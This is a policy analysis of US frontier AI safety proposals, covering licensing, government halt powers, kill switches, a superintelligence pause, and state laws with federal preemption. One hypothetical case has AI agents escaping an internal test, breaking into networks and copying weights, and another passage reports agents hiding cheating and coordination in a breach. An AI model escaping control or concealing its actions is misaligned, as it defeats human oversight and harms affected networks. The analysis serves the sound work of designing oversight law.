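| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework (April 2024) | New body or existing department | Safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks | No license, so no release |
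| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (December 2024, lapsed) | Under Secretary of Commerce | Whether officials find insufficiently mitigated risks | Release may go ahead |
| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Not clear from early accounts | Not clear from early accounts | No approval, so no release |
| National AI Charter Act framework (October 2026) | Congress or a charter authority; federal approval for high-risk systems | Charter conditions; safety shown in government tests | No charter, or no release of a high-risk system |

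### Drugs, reactors and aircraft

According to Broadband Breakfast, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, endorsed Jayapal's framework by comparing AI companies with banks, pharmaceutical manufacturers and nuclear plant operators, which must meet conditions set by the public before they can open. Those industries show that licensing can work for complicated products, but their regulators had advantages that AI regulators would lack.

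The FDA approves a drug for specific uses, mainly on the basis of controlled trials. The drug stays the same after approval, and patients don't try to make it more dangerous. By contrast, Juniper's developer might update the model every month, and some users would try to get around its safeguards. A trial of the May version would be weak evidence about the September version, especially if the developer had added tools. An AI license would need a rule for changes, such as automatic permission for small updates and a new review for added tools or further training.

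The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, not proof of absolute safety, and Congress could borrow that phrase for AI. The commission can interpret it because engineers know a good deal about how pumps, pipes and operators fail, but testers know much less about how AI models fail. A reactor also stays where inspectors can find it, while someone could copy a model's weights to another country in an afternoon.

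Reactor licensing can be slow. The operator of two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied for licenses in 2008 and received them in 2012, and the second reactor entered service in 2024. Construction problems caused much of the delay, so the full timeline is weak evidence about licensing itself. But the four-year review alone was longer than the period between the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-6 Astra.

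Aircraft certification has the most precise standard. A failure that would cause a crash must be "extremely improbable", which regulators usually take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Flight tests are too short to confirm a rate that low, so engineers measure how often each part fails and calculate how likely several failures are to happen together. Testers can't divide a language model into parts with known failure rates, so they have to test the whole model. If 300 independent attempts to defeat Juniper's safeguards all failed, testers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1% of such attempts would succeed, and with thousands of attackers, some could still get through.

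The aviation regulator also allows a manufacturer to build on an earlier approval. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX by amending the certificate for an airplane first certified in 1967. Flight-control software added to the new version contributed to both of its fatal crashes. Regulators then grounded the fleet for 20 months in the United States. An AI regulator could similarly suspend a model that runs on its developer's servers, but it could not shut down downloaded copies.

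### Irreversible harm and the incentive to wait

Supporters of licensing think some mistakes would leave no chance to learn from them. Stuart Russell told the Associated Press that AI companies themselves say there is a good chance human life ends if they create superintelligence. If that is even slightly likely, it makes little sense to wait for harm before acting.

Opponents can reply that a release license would come too late to stop a model from escaping human control, because the escape might happen during training or internal use, before the developer applied for a license. This is a strong objection to relying on a release license alone, but supporters could answer it by also licensing the largest training runs or by making internal safeguards a condition of a charter. The danger that someone will use a model to engineer a virus does rise sharply at release, when thousands of strangers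 gain access to the model.

Commercial pressure is another reason for a license. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes Schiff as seeing "too much profit motive, too much of a collective action problem" for voluntary restraint. Each company might prefer that they all delay releases, but none wants to be the only one that does.

Companies sometimes hold back, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. But its waiting periods also support Schiff's argument. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the legislation that Amodei outlined the same day included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before such use. Amodei may have had other reasons for the difference,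 but it is consistent with Anthropic being willing to wait longer if its rivals had to wait too.

Altman has also moved closer to the idea behind a license since 2025, when he told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. He and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote on 30 November that "progress beyond successive capability thresholds should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place". This puts the burden of proof on developers, as a license would. In the passage Phillips quotes, they do not say who should judge the evidence, and if developers judged their own, they would not need a license.

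### Accountability and mistakes by officials

A licensing law could require the agency to publish its standard, explain its decisions and defend them in court. Without such a law, the government may restrict models without meeting those requirements. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu complains that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A licensing law would give officials a clearer basis for refusing a release and the company a clearer basis for challenging the refusal.

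Licensing would also give officials many more chances to be wrong. Commerce suspended Fable 5 for 18 days on evidence that Anthropic disputed, and everyone could see that the model was gone. If an agency wrongly delayed an application, few people would know what they were missing. Officials would tend to wait, because they would expect blame for approving a model that helped kill people but hardly any for delaying one that might have helped a chemist find a drug.

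The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market. Critics answered that the decline had begun earlier, and a review for the FDA found that many drugs approved before 1962 did not work as claimed. This history shows that requiring approval can reduce the supply of new products, but not how many of the lost products were worth having.

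Congress could limit delays by charging fees to pay for reviewers, as it did for drugs in 1992, and by setting a deadline after which a company could ask a court to order a decision. It could also bring in outside experts. FAI, a technology policy group in Washington, supports the FRONTIER Act partly because it would put third-party experts, including former engineers at AI companies and insurance industry veterans, in charge of technical decisions. A licensing agency could instead rely on these experts' tests but make the final decision itself. But the experts would do little to prevent political favoritism if the agency could ignore them without explanation.

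### Small companies and open weights

Licensing can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If an application costs $10 million in tests, lawyers and staff, that is about 6% of the cost of Juniper's original run. The five-person start-up that retrained an open-weight model on legal documents would have spent only about $17,000 on computing, so the application would cost nearly 600 times as much.

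Congress could exempt small modifications or let the original developer's license cover them. This would solve the problem for the start-up, but not for a new company that had spent $1 billion on its first model. The new company could afford the application but might not survive six months without revenue, while an established rival could keep selling its older models. A firm deadline for the licensing decision would help the new company more than a lower fee would.

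Jayapal would limit the power of large companies by breaking them up. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both, and a chartered AI company could not run a search engine or a social network. Read literally, the proposal would force Google to choose between its AI models and its search engine. It would weaken today's leading companies, but the companies with the most lobbyists would still have an advantage when Congress voted on charters.

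The loss is likely to be greater for open-weight models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records to anyone, and researchers can study how it works. But because users can remove the safeguards, the developer could get a license only by showing that the model lacks the dangerous ability. A strict standard would therefore ban open release for any model that needed a license.

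Many open-weight models might not need a license if Congress set a high compute threshold, such as 10^26 operations. Amazon's Ergo uses 55 billion parameters for each token, according to Phillips. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Amazon would have needed about 300 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, roughly 20 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. Ergo is probably below it, unless later stages of training used an enormous amount of compute.

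For models above the threshold, the tiers in the 2024 framework are better than a single standard. An agency could first license a model for use only on its developer's servers, monitor the effects for several months, and then consider open release. This would delay developers, but the agency would have evidence from real users before deciding whether to allow open release, which nobody could reverse.

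### Delay relative to China

Trump has resisted measures that might hinder the AI industry. The Associated Press reports that he regards the industry as critical for global competition and an engine for the stock market. Amodei also argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, and he opposes a full pause. But he would let the government block models that fail independent safety tests, so he evidently thinks some government power over releases is compatible with staying ahead.

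How much ground American companies would lose depends on the kind of license. A 90-day wait before each release would put their products three months behind, but, as with the NSA's proposed review, the gap would not grow. Waits before training would add up. If every training run were delayed 90 days and the companies couldn't prepare in advance, they would be a year behind after four generations of models. Fear of losing to China is therefore a much stronger argument against licensing training than against licensing release.

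Since August 2023, China has required many public AI services to undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms. But those reviews are largely about political content. A Chinese developer could still publish a model that an American agency would have refused to license, and Americans could download it.

A license requirement would still prevent some harm if the American model was the first with a dangerous ability, because defenders would have time to prepare before a Chinese equivalent appeared. If an equally capable Chinese model was already available, refusing the license would protect almost nobody. An agency should consider whether such a model is available, but the 2024 bill would have made that difficult by excluding other large models from the baseline.

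### Licenses and free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, or requiring permission before publication. A developer could argue that model weights and code are speech, or that users have a right to receive a model's output.

The courts have not settled how far this protection extends to software. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that requiring an export license for encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, and the government then relaxed its rules. In 2001 another appeals court treated code for unlocking DVDs as speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the code did. The government would probably rely on similar reasoning for AI, since people use model weights to run a program and hardly ever read them.

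Proving that a model is dangerous would not guarantee that the government could block its release in court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information. Officials trying to stop the release of open weights could likewise have a doubtful legal case, and someone else could publish similar weights first.

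If courts treated a release as protected speech, Congress would have to substantially change any license that puts the burden of proof on the developer and treats the agency's silence as a denial. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a state system for approving films, holding that a censor must bear the burden of proof and must either approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time.

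A license would be easier to defend if it covered only commercial services run on a developer's own servers, because the government could present it as business regulation. The free-speech claim is probably strongest when a developer publishes its model's weights for anyone to study. For those cases, Congress could require the agency to seek a court order within perhaps 30 days if it wanted to stop publication, and bar the developer from publishing until a judge had ruled.

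## When could the government stop a model?

Under a halt power, a company may train, use and release a model without permission unless the government orders it to stop. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue that order alone, while Anthropic's draft bill would require the department to persuade a federal judge first. Both require an imminent risk of very large harm. For some dangers, officials could not show such a risk until it was too late for an order to help.

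| Proposal | Who could order a halt | On what finding | How fast | Role of the courts | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act as introduced | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Same day in an emergency | Review after a final order | Covered |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries, from listed causes | Depends on the judge | Approval before the halt | Apparently covered |
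| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | A covered incident | After a report due within 15 days | Probably ordinary review of agency action | Doubtful |
| Klobuchar-Cruz-Thune talks | Undecided | Model judged unsafe | Undecided | Some role, before or after a block | Undecided |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Congress, by statute; then a new agency | None for the pause | From enactment | Trials of violators | Development paused; use of finished models unclear |

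### Orders from the Commerce Secretary

Under the U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, release, or internal use. A narrow order might cut off one group of users, forbid one purpose, or allow access only while a named safeguard is working. Orders could apply to any frontier developer, including one too small to need a safety plan.

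The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip that step by explaining in writing why there was no time. Suppose a company receives the order on 20 May. It has until 30 May to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold one and decide. A provisional order lapses after 45 days at the latest, so by 4 July the Secretary must issue a final order or let the company resume. A final order needs a written finding and supporting facts. If issued on 4 July, it lasts 90 days, until 2 October, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time with a new finding.

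The company would have few grounds for going to court during those first 45 days. Until there was a final order, judges could hear only claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company that thought its order was political revenge might struggle to fit its claim within that exception. If the Secretary let a provisional order lapse without a final one, the bill, read literally, would never allow ordinary review of the provisional order. Congress would learn of each order within three days, but the Secretary would have to publish only final orders.

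At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence" but could also choose the hearing officer. After a final order, the company could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which could set the order aside only if it was arbitrary or unlawful. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so willfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

"Imminent" may also be a weaker requirement than it appears. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or huge damage. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be years away. A court might instead give the word its everyday meaning and ask whether the disaster was close. The choice between these readings could decide most cases, and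 Congress could settle it with one sentence.

Another clause gives the Secretary a reason to avoid publishing methods for judging these risks. If the department has published such methods, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making a final finding. A Secretary who never published methods would not have to prepare the assessment.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating a draft bill, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Politico obtained the text, and Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* repeats the details Politico reported. The draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, but the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act also covers chemical, radiological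 and nuclear weapons.

Commerce could not halt a model on its own, even after deciding that the model posed an imminent risk, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* notes. It would have to ask a judge of the district court in Washington to do so. No other agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

In an emergency, a federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days. If Anthropic's draft keeps this procedure, most of the delay would come from the department having to assemble evidence that a judge without technical training could follow.

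Congress has used both agency orders and court orders to stop work in dangerous workplaces. A federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger can order the miners out immediately. An inspector who finds one in a factory can warn people, but the Labor Department has to ask a court to stop the work. Letting officials act without a court makes more sense where an hour's delay could kill people, while requiring a court order makes more sense where they have days to prepare.

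Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, Reuters reports. One reason to agree with him is that Anthropic's reported ban on action by other agencies isn't limited to cases of imminent catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way to restrict a model because of such a risk, but officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a technology from a foreign military.

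Anthropic has an obvious self-interest in wanting a judge involved, because it lost two models for 18 days in June under an order that no judge had approved. It may still be right that a judge should be involved.

### The Senate's duty of care

Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, negotiated over a bill on catastrophic risks in 2026. They were close to proposing it, but disagreements with Anthropic put the agreement on hold, according to a Punchbowl report summarized in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. Among other things, the company objected to giving the Commerce Department "an ongoing injunction power". Stan reports that Cruz canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

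*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that the senators might introduce a bill the following week. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) described the terms under discussion. Developers would owe a duty of care, meaning they would have to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof of those steps and send government auditors to test the products.

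The negotiators also wanted to involve federal courts when the government tried to block a release, but they had not settled how. During a slow case, the model would stay on sale if officials had to win in court first, but not if they could block it and leave the company to sue.

A duty of care could avoid the problem of imminence because it concerns what the company does. A developer that released a model after its own tests showed that the safeguards failed would breach the duty that day, even if no attack was imminent. The public accounts don't say whether such a breach would by itself justify blocking the model, or what "reasonable" would mean.

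Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz told them there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee action would have to wait until after the election. In November he was hoping for common ground "in the next Congress", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. No public reporting up to 4 December shows that the three senators introduced a bill.

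### A shutdown switch and a general pause

Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give Homeland Security 90 days after enactment to write rules requiring covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems. Companies would have to report covered incidents within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials, Broadband Breakfast reports. The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for ordinary violations and ten times that for defying an emergency order.

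The requirement to keep a working off switch may matter more than the power to order its use. An order does little good if the company has built its model into hundreds of products and doesn't know how to turn the model off without shutting down a hospital's records. Homeland Security could require drills in which each company shows how long a shutdown takes and what else stops working.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) would pause work on advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency had established clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause would not require an order or finding about a particular model. The agency would then monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, including the ability to subvert shutdown commands. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence,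 which goes further than a halt because nobody could restart the model.

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, a company that tried to get around the pause or the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means dissolution. No official could pause one company and spare another, so favoritism would be harder than under a halt power. But a Congress or president that disliked the new agency could prolong the pause by leaving the agency without money or a director.

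### Case one: a model that can break into networks

Suppose a company finds in May that its new model, Larch, can take over well-defended networks when a user gives it only a goal. Larch took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Staff already use it to write software, and the company plans to sell access from 1 June because it considers its filters good enough.

Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce might not know about Larch's risks in time to stop it. The company's summary of internal risks is due only every three months, and its public report on Larch could appear on the day of release.

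Even if the Secretary did know, a single incident would have to meet the bill's $1 billion damage test. A cyberattack can do that much damage. The White House estimated that the 2017 NotPetya attack did about $10 billion in damage worldwide. But most cyberattacks cost far less, and the bill doesn't combine damage from separate incidents. Forty ransomware attacks costing $50 million each would do $2 billion in damage without meeting the test.

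If the Secretary could meet it, the best order would probably forbid general sale while letting software makers use Larch to find and fix flaws in their own products. A total ban would leave defenders without a tool that attackers might soon get from somebody else.

Anthropic's draft would set the same damage test, and a judge would apply it. An independent evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours after completing the assessment to tell the Commerce Department. If the evaluator finished on 20 May, the department would hear by 23 May and have nine days to get an order before the release. That is enough time for a well-prepared department, but the reported requirement is only for periodic evaluations, so the evaluator might not be examining Larch in May.

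The AI Kill Switch Act would not let the government stop Larch, because Larch has no customers and there has been no incident. The Sanders-Casar pause would have stopped the company from developing Larch, which is 20 times over that bill's compute threshold. If the company had finished Larch before the law took effect, it is unclear from the sponsors' summary whether staff could keep using it.

### Case two: agents outside the developer's control

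Suppose that during an internal test in May, agents running on Larch get onto the open internet and start breaking into other companies' systems. Each agent can operate only by sending requests to Larch. If Larch's weights are only on the developer's servers, the developer can stop every agent by refusing those requests. It loses that ability if the agents copy the weights elsewhere. Even if the developer stops the agents, any ordinary malicious code they left on victims' machines would keep running.

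Speed matters much more here because a thousand agents that each act every 30 seconds take 120,000 actions an hour. The agents might also hide what they are doing. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that over a thousand agents tried to conceal their cheating and coordination in the Hugging Face breach.

If Larch's developer took a week to notice, as OpenAI did, the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting deadline would fall on the tenth day. The Secretary could issue a provisional order that day. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the report could arrive as late as the 22nd day if that Act's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery.

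That bill might not cover the incident anyway. Broadband Breakfast reports that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and these agents escaped from a test. A government lawyer could argue that the incident was no longer part of the test once the agents entered somebody else's network. But the bill covers systems that companies offer to others, and Larch would still be unreleased. Lieu and Moran could fix both problems by covering internal use and excluding only tests that stay contained.

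Most developers would stop the agents themselves as soon as they noticed the escape, so an order would be most useful for preventing an early restart. An order under the FRONTIER Act must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary could require the developer to explain the escape and install tamper-proof logs before using Larch again.

However, the FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a loss of control regardless of the damage, but allows a halt only when there is a risk of a catastrophe. If Larch's agents had stolen data from one company, the developer could argue that they had caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The Secretary could best respond that a developer who has lost control of a model this capable once could lose it again with far worse results. That argument is strong if the risk only has to exist, but much weaker if the disaster has to be close. Anthropic's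 draft would probably lead to the same dispute before a judge.

Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. If deployment means release to the public, that authority would not cover agents that escaped from an internal test. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would combine an emergency power with evaluators inside the company, who might notice such an escape sooner.

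### Too late or too easy

An attack can be likely over several years without being imminent on any particular day. Suppose that once Larch is on sale, there is a 1% chance each month that someone uses it to do more than $1 billion in damage. The chance of at least one such attack within two years is:

1 − 0.99^24 ≈ 21%

Most people would want to prevent a disaster that had a one-in-five chance of happening. But when that risk is spread over many months, officials would have to say at the start of any given month that an attack was almost certainly not about to happen. The problem is worse with biology, because someone might get help from a model in June and then spend a year in a laboratory before anyone could detect a plot. Shutting down the model at that point would not undo what that person had learned.

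Congress could lower the standard to "a significant risk" or "a threat to national security". Officials could then act in both cases, but they could also act against almost any frontier model, since all of them can help somebody do something dangerous. The threat of a halt alone might make a company change its products or prices to please a president.

This worry is plausible. Reuters notes that the Trump administration banned Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, four months before the Commerce Department forced the company to suspend its models. The timing does not prove retaliation, and officials gave a security reason, but any company in a dispute with the administration would have to consider the possibility.

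A mistaken halt can also be expensive. If a model brings in $30 billion a year, a 45-day halt would cost about $3.7 billion in revenue, more than three times the damage threshold for a catastrophe in both bills. The public would lose less than that because many customers could switch to other models.

Mining law offers a better definition, under which a danger is imminent if it could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before someone can fix it. Congress could similarly treat a harm as imminent if waiting would remove the last good chance to prevent it. For Larch, that chance might last as long as the company controlled access. For a developer about to publish weights, it would end at publication, so officials could act beforehand even if the first attack was probably a year away.

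Congress could combine this with a shorter period before a judge gets involved. The Secretary might halt a model for up to 10 days on strong preliminary evidence, but would need a court order to extend the halt. Officials could act within hours against agents that were already loose. A company facing a politically motivated order would lose 10 days of business instead of 45. The judge would need access to technical experts who worked for neither side, and Congress would have to let the court hear claims that the Secretary had acted in bad faith.

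### After publication

If Larch's developer had published the weights on 1 June, an order on 2 June could make the developer take down its own copy and stop helping users, but could not make a stranger delete a copy. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act binds the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows of the order and acts together with them. A website that kept distributing Larch under an arrangement with the developer might fall into that last group, but somebody who downloaded Larch and ran it on their own would not.

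The bill extends an order to modified versions of the model and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. This would stop the developer from making a small change to Larch and releasing it under a new name, but it would not stop an unconnected company from doing the same, because extending an order to more models does not bind more people.

Congress could write a broader order binding everyone in the United States, including cloud companies that rent out the chips needed to run large models. That would make Larch harder to use at scale, but it would not reach users abroad or people with enough chips of their own. The same limits apply if a thief steals the weights or agents copy them to another country. The government would then have to rely on measures that work no matter who has the model, such as repairing vulnerable software and screening orders for synthetic DNA.

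## What stands between these proposals and a federal law?

To become law, a federal AI safety bill would need at least four Republican votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. Congress would also have to decide whether the bill replaces stricter state laws. Protecting those laws would make the bill easier for Democrats to support but harder for Trump to sign.

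### What three states require

California's legislature first passed a bill stronger than any law a state now has. SB 1047, which state Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of certain disasters causing at least $500 million in damage.

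Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He said the public might therefore feel safer than it was. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

Exactly a year later, Newsom signed Wiener's SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, so he can't have objected to a size threshold as such. The bills differ mainly in what happens to developers above the threshold. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure and leaves out developer liability, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) lists among SB 1047's most controversial provisions. A crude threshold does less damage when crossing it mostly means disclosing information. Newsom may also have been more comfortable with SB 53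 because it followed the advice of an expert group he had convened.

New York and Illinois have since followed California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing a template. All apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
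|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours in most cases | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Other features | Whistleblower protection | State oversight office | Whistleblower reporting duties; no local AI rules |

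New York's legislature passed a tougher bill that would have barred some risky releases, but the amended law follows California's disclosure approach. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) suggests that the three states coordinated, each adding something the others lacked.

The Illinois House passed SB 315 unanimously. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the three states have created "what is essentially a national framework". That is fair as a description of the documents required, since a developer is unlikely to write a different safety plan for each state. But none of the three laws requires approval before release or sets a test that a model must pass, so Juniper's developer could comply with all of them and still release the model in June.

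### From a three-year override to a floor

Some Republicans first tried to block state AI regulation without enacting a federal safety law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, Trump sought some of the same result through Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation.

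The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, answered that neither the president nor the commission can preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the order, which can direct lawsuits and withhold some grants but can't cancel a statute. An agency can sometimes preempt state law, but only with power from Congress.

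Federal pressure can still work without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled on suits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a frontier AI bill from Republican legislator Doug Fiefia cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026), and the bill died in the state Senate.

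Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 draft combined federal rules with a three-year ban on states enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated a model's use and deployment. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, but the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that such laws would survive. The draft allowed both readings, because requiring a developer to publish a report when it releases a model could count as regulating deployment.

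According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the federal duties in the draft closely matched those in the three state laws, so developers' obligations might not have changed much at first. States would mainly have lost the ability to respond to new dangers. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), complained that the draft turned a floor into a "federal ceiling". In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the technology industry would use it to get state laws struck down in court.

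The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, had a narrower clause. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. States could keep general laws, rules for people who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, and conditions on their own purchases. Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions no expiry date for the override of state law in its summary of the bill.

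The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit. California could argue that SB 53 is not new because it took effect before the federal law, and that Congress meant only to stop further state rules. But Trahan's summary identifies SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A court would start with the statute's text, so Congress should name those laws in the bill if it wants to displace them.

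Trahan's updated summary of 19 November now proposes "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reports. Fiefia's Utah bill, for example, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and write child-protection plans for popular chatbots. Under the July clause, Utah could have kept only the child-protection plans. Under floor preemption, it could also require safety plans stronger than the federal ones, but the federal 72-hour reporting deadline would replace its 15-day one.

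Revenue thresholds are harder to compare. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $700 million on AI development over three years would need a yearly audit under Illinois law but not under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, because the Act's large-developer tier starts at $1 billion in spending. If the federal law set only a floor, Illinois could keep requiring the audit. But a company with $200 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be exempt in Illinois and covered by the federal law. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the two laws duty by duty or as a whole. If they were compared as a whole, a court could find either one more protective. A duty-by-duty comparison would be simpler, since each company would follow the stricter rule on each subject.

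A floor would also let a state go much further than Congress. If California required a license for every frontier release, a company based there would probably have to delay its launch nationwide or withhold the model from the most populous state. That would give one legislature great influence over a national industry, though supporters of strict rules may welcome it.

A ceiling creates a different problem if it takes effect before the federal duties do. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety plans, and the first report from a licensed assessor might not arrive until 2030. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal replacement might not survive review. Congress could reduce both risks by suspending each state duty only while a matching federal duty is in force.

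### What companies and advocates want

In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that rules for frontier models belonged in federal law, while Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Both companies now have federal proposals. OpenAI published a blueprint on 2 June 2026, the week Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic also supports some state regulation. James Hartmann, who handles its state affairs, told Illinois lawmakers that developers should disclose their safety plans and test findings and report incidents to state authorities (Beecher Local, *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire*, 2026).

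Those are modest requests for a company that already publishes safety plans, so its support doesn't show that it would accept an official veto over its models. ARI contends in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that all three leading developers have walked back or worked around their own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no law or proposal requires their safety practices to be adequate. The claim about proposals fits the FRONTIER Act reasonably well, since a developer could ignore its assessor's advice, but it fits Schiff's MONITOR Act poorly because that bill would require approval before release.

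Safety and consumer groups disagree about the FRONTIER Act. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI considers the bill better than the June draft but objects to its preemption of state law and its lack of whistleblower protections. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, supports the July bill, according to a statement from Trahan carried by Capitol Releases. Fathom, which developed the bill's system of private assessors, also supports it. If the full text matches the summary, Trahan's November revision resolves ARI's objection to preemption.

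The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, wants one national standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Matt Schruers, told a panel on 1 December that "Preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and asked for a consistent approach. His example was online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they need to do it. EPIC's Alan Butler replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve direct conflicts. That would address Schruers's example, where a company can't obey both rules, but not the expense of following 50 different rules that a company can obey.

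CCIA's chief economist also estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which states enacted 131 in 2025 by CCIA's count, on subjects far removed from catastrophic risk. The estimate is therefore very little evidence of what Congress would save by displacing three frontier laws.

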